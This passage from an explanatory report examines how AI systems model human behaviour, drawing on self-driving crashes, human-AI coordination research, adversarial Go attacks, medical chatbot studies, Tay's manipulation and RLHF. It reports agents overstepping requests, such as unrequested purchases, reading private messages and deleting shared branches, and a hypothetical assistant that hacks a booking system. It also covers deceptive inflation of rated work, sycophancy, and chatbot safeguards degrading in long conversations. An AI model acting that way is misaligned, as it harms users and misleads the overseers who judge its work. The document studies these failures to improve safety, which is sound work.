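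But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach, and few involve danger. Anthropic did not report testing whether people notice dangerous steps hidden in plans. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones they would catch.

In theory, there is a good case for requesting approval less often. Suppose an automated filter forwards only 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts to a person, including 50 of the 100 dangerous ones. One in 20 of the forwarded prompts is then dangerous, and the reviewer needs to catch only 14 of those 50 to do as well as the reviewer who faced all 100,000. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires with each request, rather than an experiment on people, and finds that referring more actions to the reviewer can make the outcome less safe.

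One experiment suggests that clear prompts matter, but that showing fewer of them may not be enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

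| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action themselves | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who were asked to approve every action blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, though the two results aren't directly comparable. More than a third of Yan's prompts were about actions the user hadn't requested, and approving one was not necessarily a mistake, because a user might want the lounge pass. Still, neither group that saw fewer prompts blocked more than the people asked about every action. People who set their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 81% of their rules were "ask". When the assistant then asked them about an unrequested action, they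 approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this rule-setting group, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

A reviewer who approves a larger decision also leaves its details to the agent. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of some code). The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A careful reviewer could approve a plan with that wording but reject the command to delete the shared copies.

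## Assuming other people play well and follow the rules

Drivers and reviewers at least know that a system depends on them. A self-driving car also depends on bus drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who have never been told how it works, and it has to predict what they will do before it can choose its own path. Any AI that works or plays alongside people has the same problem.

A typical self-driving system detects the objects around the car and classifies each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else. It then predicts where each will be over the next few seconds and plans a path that avoids those places. It repeats this cycle many times a second. The prediction step contains the model of human behavior.

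Engineers have practical reasons to assume that people act sensibly and lawfully. Traffic law is written down, most road users obey it most of the time, and violations are rare enough that engineers have little data on them. In games, a computer can often calculate good moves without observing a human player.

This assumption can lead to two errors. One is expecting too much competence or courtesy, which in the noisy-rationality formula means setting β too high. Suppose giving way is worth two points more to a driver than pushing ahead. The formula predicts that the driver will push ahead 12% of the time at β = 1, but only about once in 22,000 times at β = 5. The other error is leaving a kind of behavior out of the model, which gives it a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

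New evidence can raise a low probability, but not a probability of zero. Suppose the software initially assigns a 1% chance that a bus won't yield. It then observes the bus keeping its speed, which is ten times as likely if the bus won't yield as if it will. Bayes' rule raises the 1% to about 9%, and a second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to about 50%. If the software starts at zero, the probability stays at zero no matter what the sensors record.

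### A bus that did not yield

On February 14, 2016, a self-driving Lexus from the Google project that later became Waymo was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. It had moved to the right edge of a wide lane, as human drivers do to let others pass, then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) describes how the car waited for some vehicles to pass, then angled back towards the center of the lane at about 2 mph. A bus was approaching from behind at 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side.

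Nobody was hurt. According to the accident report reproduced in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016), the test driver supervising the car saw the bus in the mirror about three seconds before contact but, like the software, wrongly believed it would slow or stop.

Google accepted some responsibility and called the collision a kind of misunderstanding that happens between human drivers every day. Its engineers reviewed the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator, then changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. The change suggests that the software could already represent a vehicle that doesn't yield, but overestimated the chance that a bus would.

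### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software predicted each object's movement by combining a typical goal for its class with its recorded positions. For example, it generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along it, but it gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal. It might still predict from such a person's measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

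The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
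| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. By a rough calculation, the car was about 350 feet away at the first detection and could have stopped in about 135 feet within Uber's braking limits. But the software did not recognize an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had designed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency. After that second it was too late to prevent the collision, the design then called only for a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

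The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This was one of several failures. The agency determined that the probable cause was the test operator's distraction by a phone, and the unstable classification and the braking rules were engineering faults. But the omission mattered because the software had no expected behavior for a pedestrian in the middle of the road.

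The Volvo's own emergency braking, a simpler system, might have done better, but Uber's software deactivated it whenever the software was in control. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active and with ideal sensors, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The braking system responded to people on a collision course, so it did not depend on where pedestrians are supposed to cross.

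The woman was breaking Arizona law, and the NTSB said drugs may have impaired her judgment. But any car on public roads will encounter people who are intoxicated or confused. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows that a long record of ordinary trips can provide little information about a rare kind of behavior. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

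### A robotaxi with too much confidence

Newer systems generally learn to predict movement from recordings of real traffic instead of assuming a goal for each class of road user. A neural network takes in a map and the recent movements of everyone nearby, then produces several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each. Some developers train a single network to steer directly from camera images, which makes its assumptions about people harder to inspect. A network can learn about jaywalking from recordings that include it, but it will have few examples of anything rare. The probabilities it assigns can also be too high or too low.

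An overconfident prediction caused an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, to crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A passenger car was slowly approaching the robotaxi's lane from the side. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted the car would move forward, but the car stopped to yield and the two collided. No one was injured.

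Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would enter the lane. The robotaxi could plan its path around that prediction and then fail to respond in time when the car stopped. Zoox found that this could happen only above 40 mph. It updated the software within nine days and recalled 270 vehicles.

Here the human driver was more cautious than the software predicted, so assuming that everyone drives well would have given a better prediction. The planner needed a realistic probability that the car would stop and a path that left room for that possibility, not an assumption that everyone drives badly.

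### Cooking with a copy of oneself

Road crashes rarely have a single cause, and nobody can rerun them with a different model of human behavior. Researchers can rerun games this way, and the results also show why assuming perfect play is safer in some settings than in others.

A program that plans for perfect play gains from an opponent's mistakes but is hurt by a partner's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a competitive game, the program chooses the option that guarantees it 3 points even against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it chooses the option that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

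The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The five kitchens included a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither can serve a soup alone.

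One agent learned by self-play, practicing only with itself, and another learned in a small population of similar agents. A third practiced with a network trained to imitate human moves. To train this network, the researchers recorded about 16 games per kitchen of people playing together and used half of the data. They trained a second network the same way on the other half to stand in for an unfamiliar human partner.

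The first two agents did very well with partners like themselves but far worse with the human stand-in. They struggled to match even the simple imitation network. The agent that had practiced with a human model did much better.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population).

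In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. It waited for its human partner to deliver a soup from that pot while the partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

The advantage over self-play was smaller with real people than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits. Carroll and colleagues left 41 games out of the main analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short, and in others the person mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to find out what would break it. When the researchers included the uncooperative games, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). This matters for deployed systems because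 some users will also test a system's limits.

An inaccurate model of human behavior can cause new failures. The researchers also tested programs that plan their moves in advance. A planner with an exact model of its partner did better than one that assumed its partner would play perfectly, but a planner with an imperfect model often got stuck in loops, partly because the researchers had removed randomness from the players' moves to make planning feasible.

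### Inventing more varied partners

Many later researchers tried to do without recordings of people by training agents with a varied pool of artificial partners. The agent learns to maximize

average over partners *p* in the pool of S(agent, *p*)

where S is the score the two earn together. In self-play, the pool contains only the agent itself. A person who plays unlike anyone in the pool has no weight in this average, so training gives the agent no direct reason to learn to cooperate with them. This is the same error as leaving jaywalkers out of a prediction model, except that here nobody has to write a rule that excludes them.

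One common method, fictitious co-play, trains a system with a pool of partner agents, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The pool also includes partly trained versions of each agent, which stand in for less skilled people, to keep the system from assuming that every partner is an expert.

People differ in their preferences as well as their skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Agents that maximize the score all learn to make onion soup, so a pool of them contains no agent that prefers tomatoes. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with that pool ruins it. The pool also needs partners with other goals, because adding more agents with the same goal would not help.

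Another approach is to deliberately give the partners different habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains each new partner to follow different conventions, such as which way to walk around the ring-shaped kitchen. In that kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method tested that scored higher on average with people than an expert human did (p = 0.045). The convention that ordinary self-play produces was the best match in only half of the situations where the conventions called for different moves.

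Varying the training environment may also help. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, and later work found that self-play across varied kitchens improves cooperation with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners by self-play across many generated kitchens, then trained the final agent with those partners in many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later, which requires predicting the partner's move.

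In a simpler game, two players must meet at the same goal. One agent had trained in varied surroundings but with only itself as a partner. When both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar, it earned about half as much as the new agent. In *Overcooked*, 73 people each played with six agents in one of two kitchens. The new agent earned significantly more than every other agent, although four of the other five had trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

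The agent changed its play to suit its partner's skill. In one situation, two pots were partly full, and either could be finished first. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to the other pot and completed that soup itself. Zhang and colleagues note that the variety of partners in the pool still limits performance. They used six trained partners and their half-trained versions, which is a small sample of possible human behavior. They also did not test the agent with people who wanted something other than a high score.

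### Beating KataGo by playing badly

KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, lost to an opponent that most amateurs could beat. When researchers attacked it, KataGo was the strongest openly available Go program and far better than any human. The argument about competitive games implies that a program that strong should rarely lose to a weak opponent.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial opponent, or adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72%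 of games.

The adversary's main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo failed to protect it in time, and the adversary captured the whole ring at once, which decided the game. The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. A human expert using it without a computer's help won 14 of 15 games against one strong bot.

The theoretical guarantee about competitive games requires a program that plays perfectly. KataGo plays very well only in the kinds of positions that come up when it plays itself, and strong players have little reason to build the strange positions the adversary used.

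Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses and then trained new adversaries against the defended programs.

| Defense | Result against known attacks | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that show the trap | Never lost to the original adversary | A retrained adversary won 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against | A new adversary won 81% when the program searched 512 positions per move |
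| A different type of neural network | Still vulnerable | Still vulnerable |

Searching more positions per move helped against some attacks. According to the project page *Iterated adversarial training*, the win rate of the new adversary in the second row fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. But another adversary still won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 positions. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who had learned to defend against one could easily handle the others, but the programs' defenses did not carry over.

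The ring attack also works on several other superhuman Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the project page *Vision transformer*. The third defense makes it unlikely that the type of network is the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may never expose a shared mistake. They have not proved this. The nine-round defense shows that adding some unusual opponents isn't enough if the program learns to beat only those opponents.

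### Expecting anything from anyone

A self-driving car that prepared for everything other people could physically do would hardly be able to drive. On an ordinary two-lane road, any oncoming driver could swerve across the center line with a second's warning. If the software rejected every path that someone could make dangerous, it would find no acceptable path, and the car would stay where it was. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

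Braking too readily is also dangerous. In April 2024, motorcycles hit two Zoox test vehicles from behind within five days. In a chronology submitted to NHTSA, Zoox reports that one vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and the other had braked hard after wrongly predicting a collision as a motorcycle wove through traffic. NHTSA concluded that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved road users with little physical protection. Zoox initially argued that the problem was not a safety defect because such situations were rare and the harm was minor, but it filed a recall in March 2025.

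A cautious action is safe only if the people nearby can predict it. The motorcyclists had their own model of how the vehicle ahead would behave, and they probably didn't expect it to brake suddenly for no visible reason.

Human drivers get through busy traffic partly by relying on others to make room. The Google car at the sandbags could have waited for a gap that required nobody to yield, but on a busy road this might have taken a long time. Moving out slowly was a reasonable way to find out whether the bus would let it in, provided the car stopped if the bus kept coming.

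## Assuming users explain themselves well and mean no harm

A self-driving car has to predict what the people around it will do, whereas a chatbot could ask its users what they need. But chatbots often answer only what users typed, so the quality of the answer depends on how well they described the problem. The company running the chatbot also relies on most users meaning no harm.

A medical exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and history in one paragraph, and its writer knew which facts mattered. A high score suggests that a model could help someone who states every relevant fact, understands the reply and acts on it. Patients often don't know which facts are relevant, which is one reason doctors interview them.

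### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized study that tested language models with ordinary people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain each scenario.

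The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each worked through one or two scenarios as if they had fallen ill at home, then chose what to do and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' odds, so if about a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. People chose the right response about 43% of the time overall, and using a chatbot didn't significantly change that.

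The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because the models often lacked the facts. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message was incomplete. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. The researchers had given these participants a written account of their symptoms. Real patients would not have one, though they would know how they felt.

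The second loss occurred between the conversation and the final answer. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of conversations but appeared in at most about a third of final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Blaming them would be unfair, because people who can already tell good suggestions from bad ones have much less need for a chatbot.

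The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

The failure fits the test for blaming a built-in model of human behavior when it comes to naming conditions, since a user who relayed the whole scenario would nearly always have been told a relevant one. It fits less well for deciding what to do, because the models recommended the right response only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario.

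### Why other tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario answered correctly.

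The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which simulated patients, played by a language model, replaced the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right response 57.3% of the time, both higher than for real people. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right response either in all ten conversations or in none. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success, and their success at choosing a response was only weakly related.

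A developer who relied on either test would have expected the chatbots to help. The simulated patients showed some of the loss in naming conditions, where they scored well below the models working alone, but none in choosing the right response, where they did about as well as the models.

### Newer models

The study's data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers responds to this objection that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The newer studies mentioned here partly support that, but none of them repeats the Oxford study's design.

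Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes research at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, on models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, which a doctor needs at the start of a case, when little is known.

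In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that each open with a vague message from a patient (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In one case, a diabetic who has skipped insulin, which can be life-threatening, writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". None of the models asked about chronic illness or medication in their first reply to this message. Across all four cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

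The researchers then added a general instruction to ask the most important questions first, after which none of the 12 first replies opened with self-care advice. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. The study is a small demonstration with one run per case, and early advice isn't necessarily dangerous. Even without the instruction, the models corrected patients' unsafe plans in 8 of 9 cases once the patients stated them.

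Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendations changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. A system that treats reassurance honestly repeated by a patient as medical evidence will underestimate the danger.

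### Chatbots that ask first

The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask more questions, as the American Academy of Family Physicians recommends in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026). Google has tested this. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users who were asking about their own symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four were designed to draw out more information.

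The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate, meaning they more often included the correct diagnosis in their top five. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed a doctor's standard list of questions or chose its own. The accuracy figures depend on the minority of participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and some of those reports may be wrong.

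People also seem to like being asked for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots, an ordinary one and one that asked for more context, without knowing which was which. They rated the one that asked as more helpful and relevant.

Both Google studies address the first loss in the Oxford study, where the model lacks the facts. They don't test whether people then choose well among the chatbot's suggestions, and some evidence suggests that a chatbot's questions make this harder. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment. For half the participants, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person received one sound answer and two that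 broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling a lock installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

It was reasonable for people to accept sound answers more often when the chatbot had asked questions first, because those answers matched their preferences better. But they also accepted faulty answers more often. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer when the fault concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They may have assumed the chatbot had already taken care of anything it asked about. These were low-stakes decisions with prepared answers, and patients might check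 medical advice more carefully. Still, a chatbot that gets better at asking questions may also need to encourage people to check its answers.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Questions also make a conversation longer, so the facts reach the model over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects performance. They split complete instructions for tasks, including programming and arithmetic problems, into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece per message.

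In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the melting can come last. A model that responds as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours, then have to abandon that answer when the melting is mentioned.

The 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The researchers also report an average drop of 39% across the six types of task, which is larger than these scores imply, so it must have been averaged differently. Performance fell even when the user sent only two messages. The models' best results on a task fell slightly, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and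 then rely too heavily on those answers.

The simulated user in this experiment was more helpful than many real users because it always stayed on topic and eventually gave enough information. Laban and colleagues therefore think their results probably underestimate the problem.

Later work suggests that some of the drop has other causes and that developers can reduce it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. For some of them, much of the loss occurred even when all the pieces arrived in a single message, so the rewording caused that part of the loss, not the conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that brought five models to between 92% and 100% of the performance they originally had when all the pieces came in one message. It notes that real users sometimes contradict themselves or get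 details wrong, unlike a user who reveals correct facts one at a time.

Newer models still score lower later in a conversation. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 by the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. Neither result shows that the conversation itself caused the drop. Follow-up questions may be harder, and the automated judge in *ToolTurns* had no access to some of the evidence the model had gathered earlier.

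### Tay and organized abuse

Someone who leaves out a symptom is at least trying to get a good answer. On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Microsoft built Tay from public data and material written by its staff, including improvisational comedians. Tay was also supposed to learn from its conversations, and Microsoft told users that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it.

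Users of the message board 4chan and others soon organized to make Tay post racist and abusive messages. Some of these messages required no learning, because Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, but it also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after its release.

Two days later, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologized on the company's blog. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which the post didn't describe. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one.

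Before releasing Tay, Microsoft had filtered content and tested the chatbot with varied groups of users, and its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce already had some 40 million users. But volunteers in a company's study have little reason to try to ruin the product, and XiaoIce was a different system used under different conditions. A few hostile people among many friendly ones might have had little effect if everyone had acted separately. On Twitter, they could share whatever worked, and their public successes encouraged others to join in.

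Tay's design would probably have worked if all its users had meant well, so the failure came largely from the model of human behavior. Having people check conversations before a chatbot trains on them would remove one route for such an attack, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from repeating abuse on request.

### People in distress

A person in a mental health crisis may mean no harm to anyone else and still use a chatbot in ways its designers didn't expect. A simple safeguard relies on such a person to state the problem plainly and call the crisis line number it provides. Some people do, but others hint at what they mean, reject the suggestion to call or keep talking for hours.

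In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged on its website that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly refers someone to a crisis line at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. As with the wrong answer about snowballs, the model performs worse in a long conversation than a single-message test would suggest.

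The same day, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April, and they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company had not intervened. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in California, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or severe psychological harm.

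OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death. In a court filing, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from getting around its safeguards. Liability is for a court to decide. As a safety measure, though, the terms are like a car manual that tells drivers to pay attention. They help only if people follow them, and a teenager in crisis is even less likely to do so than a driver. The repeated referrals are better evidence that the safeguards were doing something, but they also show that the conversations continued after many warnings.

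In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is a small share, but with about 800 million weekly users at the time, it comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The company said clinicians had helped it improve the model's responses and that its latest model stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI tested this on scenarios it had chosen for their difficulty, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model fails with real users.

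Companies also began treating young users differently. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behavior to apply stricter rules to those who seem to be minors. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy. A California law that took effect that month requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by violations sue.

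Age estimation replaces the assumption that users follow the age rules with another model of human behavior, which will also make mistakes. Adults misclassified as teenagers have to prove their age to get full access, and teenagers misclassified as adults get weaker protection. Age is also only a rough guide to vulnerability, since adults can be in crisis too.

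## Assuming approval means the answer was good

Chatbots learn how to answer partly from people's ratings, and people often give better ratings to answers that agree with them. A chatbot trained this way can become sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear. The training works as intended only if people approve of answers because the answers are good.

### From two answers to a reward

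Training on human feedback starts with a language model that can already write fluently. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They adjust it until the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

matches the raters' choices as closely as possible. This is the noisy-rationality formula for two options, with β = 1. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters because people could not judge so many answers.

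The formula's imaginary rater sees everything relevant about both answers and judges them by long-term interest, with only random errors. If real raters were like this, the method would be sound. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that enough choices by such a rater would reveal how much better any outcome is than any other.

Raters make systematic errors. Suppose they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores would be about 0.4 points higher for the wrong answer. A language model that only maximized the score would give the wrong answer every time, even though raters preferred the right one 40% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

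### The stolen reservation

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan describes a user who asks an AI assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees only that there is a reservation, and approves. In another of Dragan's examples, the rater sees everything but doesn't judge by their own long-term interests. People with an addiction may want to quit, yet in the moment give higher ratings to answers that encourage the addiction.

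Lang and colleagues analyze raters who see only part of what happened. In their model, the rater estimates how good the whole outcome was, then chooses based on that estimate, following the noisy-rationality formula. Standard training treats the estimate as the real value, so the AI learns to maximize how good its work looks.

Suppose a genuine reservation is worth 10 points to the user, an honest "no tables left" is worth 0 and a stolen reservation is worth −10. A user who sees a reservation and thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant stole it values it at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the theft scores 9 and the honest answer scores 0. The honest answer would score higher only if the user thought the chance of theft was above 50%.

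A suspicious user creates a different problem when the restaurant does have tables. If the user thinks there is a 50% chance of theft, they will score a genuine reservation at 0. The assistant can raise its score by attaching a long record of how it made the booking. If having to read the record takes 3 points off the reservation's value to the user, the score rises from 0 to 7 while the real value falls from 10 to 7.

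Lang and colleagues call the theft "deceptive inflation", because the assistant makes the user overestimate its work. They call the unnecessary record "overjustification", because the assistant gives up real value to correct the user's underestimate.

The main theorem covers cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If the behavior that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because a behavior's apparent value minus its real value equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The behavior that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the best behavior, so this difference is larger for it. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, on average, or underestimate it less.

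The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. As a remedy, Lang and colleagues tried giving the training algorithm information about what the rater could see and what the rater believed about the rest. In four small simulated cases, standard training failed every time, while the corrected version found the best behavior in three, one of them by luck. Outside a simulation, a developer would have to find out what each rater believes about events the rater never saw.

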